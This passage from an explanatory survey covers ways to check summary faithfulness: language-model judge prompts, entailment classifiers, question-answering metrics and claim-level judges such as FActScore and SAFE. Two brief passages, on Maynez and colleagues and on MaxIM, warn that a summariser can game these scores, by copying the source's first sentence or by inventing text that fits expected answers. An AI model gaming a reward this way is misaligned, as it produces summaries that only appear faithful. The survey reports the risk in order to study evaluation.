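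- Another sentence about the golf article had a player "tying the record" with his two holes-in-one. Annotators were divided, with some choosing "benign" or "questionable". Ding and colleagues call it fabricated, because the record was for five holes-in-one by all players that day.

The third case is weak evidence against the labels, since the annotators may just have misread a confusing article. The first two are stronger. In both, asking what a reader would need to know gives a reason that another person can check, rather than the opinion we would get by asking whether a reader would mind.

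VeriGray identifies the sentences that need outside knowledge but leaves open whether a summariser should write them. A developer eventually has to decide, and the answer depends on the readers and the kind of text. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) describes "circumstantial inference", in which a summary fills in something that the speakers left unsaid because they both knew it. For example, two colleagues may discuss a meeting without mentioning whose meeting it is. Barring such inferences would make summaries hard for an outsider to follow, but allowing them lets through some wrong guesses.

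### What judges' instructions said in 2026

When a language model grades faithfulness, its prompt has to specify how much inference to allow. Prompts published within a few months of each other differ on this.

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate pairs of conversations about a document and put a deliberate flaw in one of them to test how well judges spot it. Before accepting a pair, they have a model check that the document supports everything else the assistant says. They tell this model to accept paraphrases, "reasonable inferences" and synthesis across several statements, but to reject extrapolation and invented details.

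*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (Noonan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn documents into a database of facts. A judge compares each fact with its document, and its prompt allows paraphrase and direct inference, but the inference must be "strictly logical" and use only the text provided. A fact that needs outside knowledge to support it counts as hallucinated. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, uses a similar rule. Each claim in a reasoning step must be supported by the context or logically derivable from it, and a leap of logic counts as an error.

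*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools and documents, takes a middle position. In one of its prompts, a claim is grounded if it follows by trivial common-sense reasoning, and "partially grounded" if it needs less trivial common sense. A fourth label, "unsure", covers ambiguous texts, much like VeriGray's last class.

Read literally, the rules give these verdicts on S2, the golf sentence and S4:

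| Rule | S2, £670,000 a month | Six Masters wins | S4, coast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | attributable | depends on what the hearer knows about golf | not attributable |
| VeriGray | implicitly supported | out-dependent | out-dependent |
| Tang and colleagues | grounded | probably grounded | not grounded |
| Naik and colleagues | grounded | partially grounded, or ungrounded if golf customs are not common sense | ungrounded |
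| Noonan and colleagues | faithful | hallucinated | hallucinated |

S2 passes under all three judge prompts because it needs only division, although a pedantic judge could object to the rounding. The golf sentence gets a different verdict under each prompt. Tang and colleagues do not forbid outside knowledge, and a judge that knows golf will probably find six Masters wins a reasonable inference from six green jackets. Noonan and colleagues reject the inference because nothing in the article links the jacket to the tournament. In practice, even a strict judge may accept the sentence. When Ding and colleagues gave language models the VeriGray definitions, the models mostly classed out-dependent sentences as supported.

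Some prompts restrict outside knowledge without setting a limit on inference. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tell their judge to use only the legal passages provided and no outside legal knowledge. They add worked examples but no general rule for inference. In one example, the context is that a tenant may end a lease "only after giving written notice", and the answer that the tenant may end it after giving written notice counts as fully supported. Most readers would agree, but strictly the context makes notice necessary, not sufficient, because the lease could impose other conditions. A judge that follows the example will allow inferences like this, while one that concentrates on the prompt's ban on assumptions may not.

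These verdicts help determine which responses a reward model is trained to prefer. When the passages contain the answer and two responses both attempt it, Franzone and colleagues prefer the more faithful one and consider correctness only if they tie. Preferences rebuilt from the labels of four different judges matched those of the main judge 91.7% of the time. That agreement is reassuring, but all four judges had the same instructions, so it doesn't show that another reasonable rule about inference would pick the same winners.

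If a rubric gives "supported by the context" the same weight as in the library example, an otherwise perfect answer that mentions six Masters wins scores 1.00 from a judge that accepts the inference and 0.69 from one that doesn't.

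## Checking a summary by textual entailment

Before researchers could give a language model written instructions for grading faithfulness, one of their main tools was the entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled "entailed", "neutral" or "contradicted". It has no written rule about how much inference to allow, so its strictness depends on the labels in its training data.

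### The procedure

One common version of the check has five steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Pair every source sentence (the premise) with every summary sentence (the hypothesis).
3. Run the classifier on each pair and keep its probability for "entailed".
4. For each summary sentence, take the highest probability across the source sentences.
5. Average these maxima over the summary.

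As a formula, for a summary with n sentences:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ E(dᵢ, sⱼ)

Here E(dᵢ, sⱼ) is the probability that source sentence dᵢ entails summary sentence sⱼ. Taking the maximum assumes that one supporting source sentence is enough, and averaging assumes that every summary sentence needs support. Other versions use the whole source as a single premise.

Suppose a summary of the bridge article consists of S1, S3 and S4. These probabilities are illustrative:

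| Source sentence | S1, shut over cracked cables | S3, four cables | S4, coast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder Bay bridge opened in 1931. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The council closed it on Monday after engineers found cracks in two cables. | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Repairs will cost £4 million and take six months. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The summary scores (0.90 + 0.04 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.33. S1 scores below 1 because the second source sentence calls the bridge "it", and that sentence alone doesn't identify what the council closed. S3 and S4 get almost the same score, although the source contradicts S3 and doesn't mention the coast road. Both "neutral" and "contradicted" lower the probability of "entailed", and the formula ignores the difference between them.

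### A disappointing start

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used this formula to choose among summaries of the same news article. A summarisation system normally assigns probabilities to many candidates and outputs the most probable one. Falke and colleagues instead picked the candidate with the highest entailment score.

The first test of this reranking used 107 articles for which crowdworkers had found at least one correct and one incorrect candidate summary. The summarisation system's first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of them. Reranking with a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, cut this to 28.0%. Two older classifiers reduced the error rate slightly, and two others increased it.

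On new articles, reranking with ESIM, one of the older classifiers, raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. It corrected 11 summaries and made 14 incorrect, a difference too small to show harm but with no sign of a benefit. Falke and colleagues could not include BERT, the most promising classifier, in this harder test because it was not available to them.

Some of the classifiers' mistakes were obvious. One article reported that a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate summary said "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All the classifiers shown for this example gave that sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Nearly every word in it comes from the article, and Falke and colleagues point out that entailment classifiers tend to rely on shared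 words. They also suspect that the training data, much of it based on photo captions, was too unlike news.

### Training on artificial errors

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) made training data from news articles for FactCC, a checker that compares each summary sentence with the whole article. They thought comparing single sentences was not enough, because a summary sentence may draw on several parts of the source and because words like "it" tie source sentences together.

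To make a training pair, a program picks a sentence from an article. It keeps the sentence as a correct claim, or paraphrases it by translating it into another language and back. It then makes incorrect claims with simple rules:

- Negate a verb, so that "snow was predicted" becomes "snow wasn't predicted".
- Swap a pronoun, so that "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife".
- Replace a name, date or number with another from the same article.

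This produced about a million pairs at very little cost. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT on them and tested the resulting model, FactCC, on 503 summary sentences that they had labelled themselves. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. BERT trained on MultiNLI, a general entailment dataset, reached only 52%. However, the researchers had removed the neutral pairs from MultiNLI before training, so that classifier saw no examples of claims that the premise neither supports nor contradicts.

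FactCC's own data has a similar gap, because the rules that generate it alter what is in the article but never add a new event. They could turn two cracked cables into four by taking the number from the repair bill, as in S3, but could not produce the coast road in S4 or the mayor's resignation in S5. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to create by rule.

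### Sentence by sentence

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed the length of the input. Entailment datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, so a classifier trained on them does poorly with a whole article as the premise. In their example, the source has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of which is unsupported. Given the full texts, the classifier put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When it scored each summary sentence against each source sentence, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67.

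This is the formula Falke and colleagues used, but with better classifiers. It achieved a balanced accuracy of 72.1% across six collections of labelled summaries, compared with 62.8% for FactCC. FactCC had scored 75.9% on its own test set, so it did not generalise well to other summaries.

Laban and colleagues also tested the effect of splitting separately. With a classifier trained only on MultiNLI, pairing sentences raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a stronger classifier, also trained on claims about Wikipedia revisions, pairing sentences made no difference (72.1% either way), and pairing the whole source with one summary sentence at a time did slightly better, at 73.1%. Splitting the source therefore seems to help mainly when the classifier is weak.

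A second weakness is that the maximum depends on a single value. If a classifier wrongly predicts entailment for one unrelated pair in a hundred, and its errors are independent, an unsupported claim has a 39% chance of at least one false match in a 50-sentence article. To reduce this sensitivity, Laban and colleagues built a variant that counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges and applies learned weights to the counts. This variant reached 74.4%.

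Averaging the sentence scores hides isolated errors. If nine sentences in a summary score 0.95 and one scores 0.04, the summary still gets 0.86. Using the lowest sentence score instead means that a good summary can be rated poorly because of one mistaken score, and in Laban and colleagues' tests it reduced balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%.

### Claims that need several source sentences

Consider a new summary sentence about the bridge: "A bridge opened in 1931 will be shut for six months." The year is in the first source sentence, the closure is in the second and the six months are in the third. Most readers would accept the claim, assuming that the bridge stays shut during the repairs. A sentence-pair check might give these values:

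| Premise | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|
| First sentence (opened in 1931) | 0.05 |
| Second sentence (closed on Monday) | 0.08 |
| Third sentence (six months of repairs) | 0.12 |
| Whole source | 0.90 |

The highest entailment score from any single source sentence is 0.12, so a supported summary sentence scores much like an invented one. Laban and colleagues call this kind of summary sentence a fusion. They tried splitting the source into blocks of two sentences, which helped slightly in their tests, but here the six months would be in the second block and the rest of the claim in the first. The dependable solution is a classifier that can handle a long premise.

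Zha, Yang and colleagues sought a better classifier by training AlignScore (2023) on a large amount of data. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that AlignScore has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. *MiniCheck* instead used only 14,000 synthetic examples, designed to require several sentences at once, and 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset.

One of its two methods starts from a claim and builds a document around it. Applied to the bridge, it would go roughly like this:

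1. A language model breaks the claim into separate facts, one of which is that the bridge will be shut for six months.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only in combination, such as "The bridge will stay shut until the repairs are finished" and "The repairs will take six months".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the sentences for every fact, which gives a supported example.
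4. It writes another version without one of the sentences, which gives an unsupported example if GPT-4 confirms that the fact no longer follows.

The second method starts from real documents, deletes a sentence at a time, and has a model recheck whether the claims still follow. In a sample of 80 pairs, only about four in five labels matched those that three of the researchers agreed on after discussion. Even so, removing the synthetic data reduced the best model's balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 59.9%.

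*MiniCheck* tested checkers on ten datasets, covering both summaries and answers to questions:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck (largest version) | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| SummaC, maximum and average | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| SummaC, learned weights | 62.1% | $0.85 |

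The learned version of SummaC came last here, although it beat the simple version in its own paper. The results differ largely because of the thresholds used to turn a score into a yes or no. Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset, whereas this table uses one fixed threshold. With tuned thresholds, the learned version rises to 71.3%. The fixed threshold is the more realistic test, because someone checking a new kind of text may have no labelled examples to tune on.

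*MiniCheck* also takes a maximum across source documents, so a claim counts as supported if any single document supports it. None of the test datasets required combining evidence from several documents. An answer that takes the closing date from one document and the repair time from another could still fail the check unless the documents are joined into one premise.

### Agreement with human judgements

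Maynez and colleagues had compared entailment with older metrics in 2020, using their annotated XSum summaries. They measured Spearman correlation, which is 1 when a metric ranks summaries exactly as the annotators do and 0 when the rankings are unrelated:

| Metric | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
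| ROUGE (three versions) | 0.162 to 0.197 | 0.095 to 0.125 |

BERTScore resembles ROUGE but compares words by similarity of meaning. Entailment was clearly the best of the three measures, though its correlation of 0.431 is only moderate. Some correlation with truth was likely in any case, because few of the unfaithful summaries in the study were true.

They then used the entailment score to choose one of four systems' summaries for each article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. The share that were faithful or true rose from 34.7% to 38.6%, while ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, fell from 38.4 to 35.9. The gain was modest, partly because a selector can't choose a faithful summary when none of the four systems has written one.

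Maynez and colleagues also warned that the measure is easy to game. A document always entails its own first sentence, so a summariser that just copies this sentence gets a perfect score, even if the summary is useless. They recommended combining entailment with a measure such as ROUGE, which compares the summary to a reference summary. The weakness becomes more serious if the entailment score is used as a training reward.

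These figures are now mainly of historical interest because both the classifier and the summarisers are old. In 2022, *TRUE* made a broader comparison of 12 metrics on 11 datasets from summarisation, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing. It used ROC AUC, the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, which is 50% for guessing.

A large entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters averaged 81.5%, SummaC averaged 81.4%, and Q², a metric based on asking and answering questions, averaged 80.7%. No other metric in the main comparison exceeded 72.2%, and FactCC scored 66.7%. The large classifier used the whole source as its premise, which is further evidence that a strong classifier doesn't need the source cut into sentences. A smaller version of it averaged 76.8%.

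Averaging the scores of the three leading metrics raised the result to 86.0%, so their errors were partly different. All three did worse on sources longer than about 200 words. They also missed small errors in otherwise accurate texts. In one example, the generated text described "philately" as a French word, but according to the source it is an English word that came from a French one.

Honovich and colleagues examined 80 texts that all three metrics appeared to misjudge and found that the human label was wrong in 35, compared with 10 in 100 randomly chosen texts. The labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest cases, so a small difference between good checkers is weak evidence that one is better.

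In the dialogue data, a reply that includes "I've never heard of stamps" may fail the entailment check because no document entails the remark, even though it makes no claim about the subject. *TRUE* suggests removing such remarks before the check. The same problem affects answers written for users.

### Trained checkers and large language models

Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, conclude that evaluators based on language models usually agree most closely with human judgements. This finding is little help in choosing between a trained checker and a prompted model, because they count almost any metric built on a transformer as such an evaluator, including most of the entailment classifiers described here.

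*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compares MiniCheck and AlignScore directly with GPT-4o on summaries of long documents, and which did better depended on the collection. On one collection of report and paper summaries, MiniCheck separated consistent from inconsistent summaries better than GPT-4o, with a ROC AUC of 88% against 82%. GPT-4o did much better on UniSumEval, a collection with summaries by newer models, where its balanced accuracy on single sentences was 76%, against 61% for MiniCheck and 62% for AlignScore.

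The results on UniSumEval depend heavily on what wrote the summary. These are correlations between each checker's score and the share of a summary's sentences that annotators accepted:

| Checker | Summaries by older systems | By open language models | By proprietary language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
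| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

On summaries by the proprietary models, which include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, almost every checker's score was unrelated to the human judgements. Zhong and Litman attribute this to subtler errors. For example, one summary called a character a space pirate, although he hunts space pirates in the story, and most of the checkers missed the error. The correlations may also be low because nearly all the summaries are almost free of errors, so the human scores hardly vary and leave little variation for a checker's scores to match.

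False alarms are common too. Annotators found errors in 392 of the 5,299 sentences in UniSumEval. AlignScore flagged 904 sentences, and its detection rates for the different types of error imply that about 154 of those flags were correct, for a precision of 17% and a recall of 39%. FineSurE, which prompts a language model to explain and classify errors, found far more of the errors, but most of its flags were still wrong. It flagged 1,129 sentences, about 285 of them correctly, for a precision of 25% and a recall of 73%.

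The choice between a trained classifier and a prompted model is also less clear-cut than it used to be. One of the strongest systems on single sentences was a 7-billion-parameter language model trained specifically to check claims. Most of the 2026 work on judges and rewards described earlier, including RankJudge, VAKRA and the legal reward model, used prompted models. These can follow a written rule about inference and outside knowledge, which a trained classifier can't. A small classifier is still attractive for millions of checks, but GPT-4o and its contemporaries are no longer a fair measure of what a prompted model can do.

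### What a high score means

An entailment score is a classifier's estimate of whether one text supports another, not of whether either is true. With the whole source as its premise, a perfect classifier would pass only the faithful bridge sentences, S1, S2 and S6. A real classifier might get S2 wrong because checking it requires division. Using the classifier's "contradicted" label as well would separate the miscounted cables in S3 and the corrected year in S7 from the additions in S4 and S5. It would not separate the true addition, the coast road, from the invented one, the mayor's resignation.

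S6, which gives the wrong opening year, nearly copies the article's first sentence. Maynez and colleagues warned that a summary copied from the article always passes, and in this case such a summary would be false. If the newspaper corrected the year in its article to 1932, S6 would start to fail and S7 would start to pass, although nothing about the bridge had changed.

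## Checking a summary by asking and answering questions

An entailment classifier can give S3 a low score, but the score doesn't show that "four" is the wrong word or that the source has "two". *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) and *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) proposed a check that should supply this detail. It turns the statements in a summary into questions and looks for the answers in the source.

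### The procedure

Versions differ, but most follow these steps:

1. Pick phrases in the summary, usually names, numbers and noun phrases, and treat each one as an answer.
2. Have a model write a question for each phrase, using the summary as context.
3. Discard any question that a second model can't answer from the summary itself.
4. Have the second model answer the remaining questions from the source, or report that the source has no answer.
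5. Compare each answer with the phrase from the summary, and average the similarities.

For the unfaithful bridge sentences, the main questions would be:

| | Phrase | Question | Answer from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | four | How many cables were cracked? | two |
| S4 | the coast road | What does the bridge carry? | no answer |
| S7 | 1932 | When did the bridge open? | 1931 |

All three phrases fail the check. For S3 and S7, it also shows what the source has instead, which an editor could use to correct the summary, but in S7 that change would replace the true year with the newspaper's mistake. The invented resignation in S5 and the coast road both get "no answer", so this check doesn't separate true additions from false ones either.

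### Comparing the two answers

The early versions compared answers by word overlap, using F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in one answer + words in the other)

Durmus and colleagues give the example of two answers, "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump". Scorers normally ignore "the", so the answers have two and six words, with two in common. F1 is 4/8, or 0.5, although both answers name the same man.

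Suppose the checker picks "four cables" from S3 instead of "four". It asks "What was cracked?", and the answer from the source is "two cables". The two answers share one of their two words, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 2/4, or 0.5, the same score as the correct answer above.

Correct answers can also score zero if they share no words. Wang and colleagues asked where archaeologists had found some mummified birds, and got "ancient Egypt" from the summary and "six separate catacombs" from the article. In 8% of the 400 cases they checked by hand, both answers were correct but worded too differently to match under F1. Requiring an exact match instead lowered their metric's correlation with human judgements from 0.55 to 0.46 on one of two datasets and barely changed it on the other.

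Later systems use a trained model for this step. Q², the question-based metric that *TRUE* tested, includes an entailment model, so question-based and entailment-based checks overlap.

### QAGS and FEQA

QAGS, a metric from Wang and colleagues, picks ten phrases from a summary, generates ten candidate questions for each, and keeps the 20 most probable questions that pass its filters. It then answers each question from the article and again from the summary, and compares the two answers.

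FEQA hides a phrase in a summary sentence and has a model turn the rest into a question, so that "Sally was born in 1958" becomes "When was Sally born?". The hidden phrase is the expected answer, so the question-answering model only has to read the source.

QAGS and FEQA both agreed with human judgements better than word-overlap metrics did. On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, compared with 0.30 for the best overlap metric. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.) On 239 XSum summaries, QAGS reached only 0.17 and the best overlap metric 0.13, even though the researchers had added the journalist's sentence to each article to supply missing facts such as first names. FEQA, tested on different summaries with different annotators, reached 0.32 on CNN and Daily Mail and 0.26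 on XSum.

Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, changing one part of the system at a time. Replacing the weakest of three question-answering models with the strongest lowered the correlation on CNN and Daily Mail from 0.55 to 0.51. Asking more questions raised it, from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

In their hand check of XSum cases, the model answered 32.5% of the questions wrongly when using the article, compared with 1.75% when using the summary. A single question is therefore weak evidence, but an average over many can still be informative.

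### Questions drawn from the source

A summary consisting only of S1, "The council shut the bridge on Monday over cracked cables", would pass both metrics, even though it leaves out the cost and length of the repairs. Testing whether the source entails the summary can't detect the omission, because the source supports everything in the summary. Recall measures how much of the important content the summary retains.

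Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, run the check in both directions. Questions drawn from the summary and answered from the source measure precision, as in QAGS. Questions drawn from the source and put to the summary measure recall:

recall = Σ w(q) × P(the summary answers q) / Σ w(q)

The weight w(q) is an estimate of how important the question is. Scialom and colleagues trained a model to predict it from existing human-written summaries, labelling a question as important if the human summary contained an answer. These are made-up weights for the bridge article:

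| Question from the source | Weight | Does S1 answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | 0.1 | no |
| When did the council close the bridge? | 0.8 | yes |
| Where did engineers find cracks? | 0.7 | yes |
| How much will repairs cost? | 0.6 | no |
| How long will repairs take? | 0.8 | no |

If the model assigns each of its answers a probability of 1, recall is 1.5/3.0, or 0.5. QuestEval takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so if precision is 1, the summary scores 0.67.

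Under the recall formula, a summary gets credit for answering a question, whether or not the answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this because "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" have zero word overlap, although they mean the same thing. One of their examples is an article about a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace. A summary that wrongly places the Changing of the Guard at St James's Palace still answers the question of where it was held, so it gets credit for recall. The error has to be caught using questions drawn from the summary.

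Their ablations show that the two directions measure different things:

| Questions used | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| From the summary only | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| From the source only | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.39 |

"Relevance" here means the balance between important and superfluous information. The combined score is the better overall measure of quality, but the first kind of question alone is better for checking only whether a summary is faithful.

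### What matters in the pipeline

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, went back to questions from the summary, arguing that questions from the source confuse consistency with relevance. They tested options for each part of the pipeline on the benchmark that Laban and colleagues had assembled:

| Change to the best combination | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Ask only about names and similar entities | 66.4% |
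| Use the weakest question writer | 67.0% |
| Use the weakest answering model | 75.7% |
| Compare answers by F1 instead of a trained model | 71.7% |
| Check only whether the source has an answer | 73.3% |
| Keep questions that the summary can't answer | 73.8% |
| Use the model's best guess when the source has no answer | 72.1% |

The question-writing model matters much more than the answering model. The best question-writing model produced long, clumsy questions that copied most of their words from the summary. For a sentence about the football pundit Paul Merson, it wrote "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the answering model correctly found "Townsend's call-up". When given the fluent question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", the answering model returned "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored only 0.30 as a match.

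Checking only whether the source contains an answer to the question worked better than comparing answers by F1. A long question already includes most of the summary's claim, so if the source contains an answer, the claim is probably supported.

On the test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment metric tested. A version that combined QAFactEval with an entailment metric, using labelled examples to set the weights, reached 79.5%.

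### A correlation of 0.044

Maynez and colleagues had found almost no value in the method. On their XSum annotations, the correlation with faithfulness was 0.044 for question answering and 0.431 for entailment. Maynez and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- The question writer had learned from text written by people, but here it had to work from the output of summarisation systems.
- A hallucinated summary tends to produce questions that contain the hallucination.
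- Matching answers are poor evidence of faithfulness when the summary is a single, highly compressed sentence.

One hallucinated summary claimed that a South Yorkshire coal mine had collapsed because a coal mine had been lost. The generated question was "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the answer was "coal" whether it was taken from the summary or the article. The summary therefore passed the check because of a detail unrelated to its error.

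Later work makes the result look less damning. Maynez and colleagues generated only about 1.5 questions per summary, and the QAGS ablation suggests that using so few weakens the measure. Fabbri and colleagues tested newer metrics on the same annotations and found correlations of 0.45 for QuestEval, 0.29 for QAFactEval and 0.18 for a sentence-by-sentence entailment classifier. They used Pearson correlation where Maynez and colleagues used Spearman, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The implementation seems to matter more than the choice between questions and entailment. The coal mine example is harder to dismiss because better models would give the same answer.

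### Finding the wrong words

The main attraction of the method was that it should show which part of a summary is wrong. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested this on summaries in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. They compared QuestEval and QAFactEval with a trivial baseline that flags a content word if it does not appear in the article. The table gives F1 for locating errors, counting only phrases that both question-based metrics evaluated:

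| Method | XSum, first collection | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lookup | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Entailment between linked words | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Word lookup probably does well because many of the errors are words that don't appear in the article. It would miss a claim that the bridge opened on Monday. Even so, both question-based metrics scored lower than word lookup on every collection.

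The main cause, as Maynez and colleagues suspected, is that questions inherit errors from the summary. S7 has two phrases to check, "1932" and "the bridge". The question "When did the bridge open?" correctly shows that 1932 does not match the source. But the question for "the bridge" is "What opened in 1932?", which repeats the wrong year. A strict answering model finds nothing in the source that opened in 1932, so the metric wrongly flags "the bridge". A lenient model ignores the year and answers "the Alder Bay bridge", so the metric avoids the false alarm but gives an unfaithful sentence credit for a match.

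In the second XSum collection, 99% of QAFactEval's questions about unfaithful summaries repeated at least one unsupported word, compared with 48% of QuestEval's. On CNN and Daily Mail, QAFactEval correctly passed 93% of supported phrases when the question had no such errors, but 65% when it contained material from outside the article.

These false alarms do not harm the score for the whole summary, because they occur only in summaries that already contain an error. A metric can therefore be good at identifying unfaithful summaries even if it marks the wrong words in them.

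Shorter questions inherit fewer errors, but they can be too vague. One summary correctly mentioned heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary but several in the article, so the model could reasonably output "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" and make the correct county look wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better questions would help by writing 2,186 questions themselves, in short, medium and long versions. None of the lengths beat the automatic questions. Picking the best question for each phrase in hindsight did beat them, but that requires knowing where the errors are. They conclude that researchers should favour entailment, because a question containing nearly the whole sentence amounts to a weak entailment test with an extra step for comparing answers.

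Coverage is another problem. About a quarter of the unsupported words in these collections were outside names and noun phrases, and many of these were verbs and prepositions. QAFactEval's filter also discarded around 30% of the phrases the metric was supposed to check, and Kamoi and colleagues counted the discarded phrases as passed.

### Questions or entailment

A list of questions and answers is easier for a person to inspect than an entailment probability. Questions drawn from the summary can show that the source has "two" where the summary has "four", and questions drawn from the source can show what the summary leaves out. Given Kamoi and colleagues' results, a reader should treat mismatches found with the summary's questions as possible errors to check.

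Question-based checking also takes more computation. QAFactEval selects more than ten phrases per summary, and each needs a question, a trial answer from the summary, an answer from the source and a comparison. This takes about 40 model runs, while an entailment classifier that accepts the whole source needs one run per summary sentence. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, likewise describes question-based metrics as easier to interpret but computationally demanding.

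Malin and colleagues note that the result of a question-based check depends on both the question writer and the answering model. If writing, answering and comparing each succeed 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Checking entailment involves fewer steps, and its errors compound mainly when a system takes a maximum over many source sentences. Averaging over many questions reduces random errors, but not errors inherited from the check's components, which affect many questions about the same summary in the same way.

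### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Question answering is no longer the obvious way to check faithfulness alone. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared QAFactEval with AlignScore, MiniCheck and two methods that prompt GPT-4o. FineSurE, one of the prompted methods, gave the steadiest results across six kinds of text and was best on four. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries Generated by Large (and Small) Language Models* (2025) used a language model both to answer questions and to check a list of facts extracted from the summary, and described the second method as more direct. Checking a fact such as "four cables were cracked" avoids turning it into a question and comparing two answers.

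Researchers still use the older metrics where they have no reference summaries or better tools. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation system for less-resourced languages, uses QAGS and QuestEval for evaluation.

Questions have a clearer advantage when the aim is to improve a summary. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write 6 to 12 questions about a long document and counts how many can be answered from the summary. It then writes questions from the summary and answers them from the document. The summariser receives the unanswered questions and mismatched answers as instructions for a revision. In the bridge example, the feedback might be that the summary omits the length of the repairs and has "four" where the source has "two".

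This raised coverage scores by up to 84% and consistency scores by up to 47% on summaries that started out poor. Answer comparison is still a weak point, because Nguyen and colleagues use word overlap or the similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Different answers, such as 1931 and 1932, may well have similar embeddings.

Answering questions from a summary can also supply a training signal. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, train a model to keep a running summary while it reads, for example, a scientific paper in pieces. Part of the reward is how much the summary raises the probability of the right answers to later questions:

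reward = log [P(answer given the summary) / P(answer without it)]

A summary that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6 receives a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. Jeong and colleagues warn that a summariser trained on this reward alone could invent plausible text that happens to fit the answers. They therefore add a second reward that ties each new summary to the previous one and to the text the model has just read.

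## Which criterion a language-model judge applies

A language-model judge can check a statement from a summary directly, without turning it into a question first. The usual method works claim by claim:

1. Split the output into claims that each state one fact, and rewrite them to make sense alone. "It opened in 1931" becomes "The Alder Bay bridge opened in 1931".
2. Set aside anything that makes no factual claim, such as an offer of further help.
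3. Give the judge each claim, some evidence, and a rule for deciding whether the claim passes.
4. Combine the verdicts, usually by taking the share of claims that pass.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this method popular with *FActScore*, the share of claims that the evidence supports. They applied it to biographies written by language models, and ChatGPT scored 58%. The models wrote from memory, without a source article, so the score measures factuality, and the evidence was Wikipedia, used as a proxy for what is true.

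SAFE, from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. A language model writes several queries for each claim, reads the results and decides whether they support it. On about 16,000 claims from the *FActScore* biographies, SAFE's labels matched the human labels 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. The original annotators had worked from Wikipedia, so some of the disagreements may be due to the different evidence rather than to errors of judgement.

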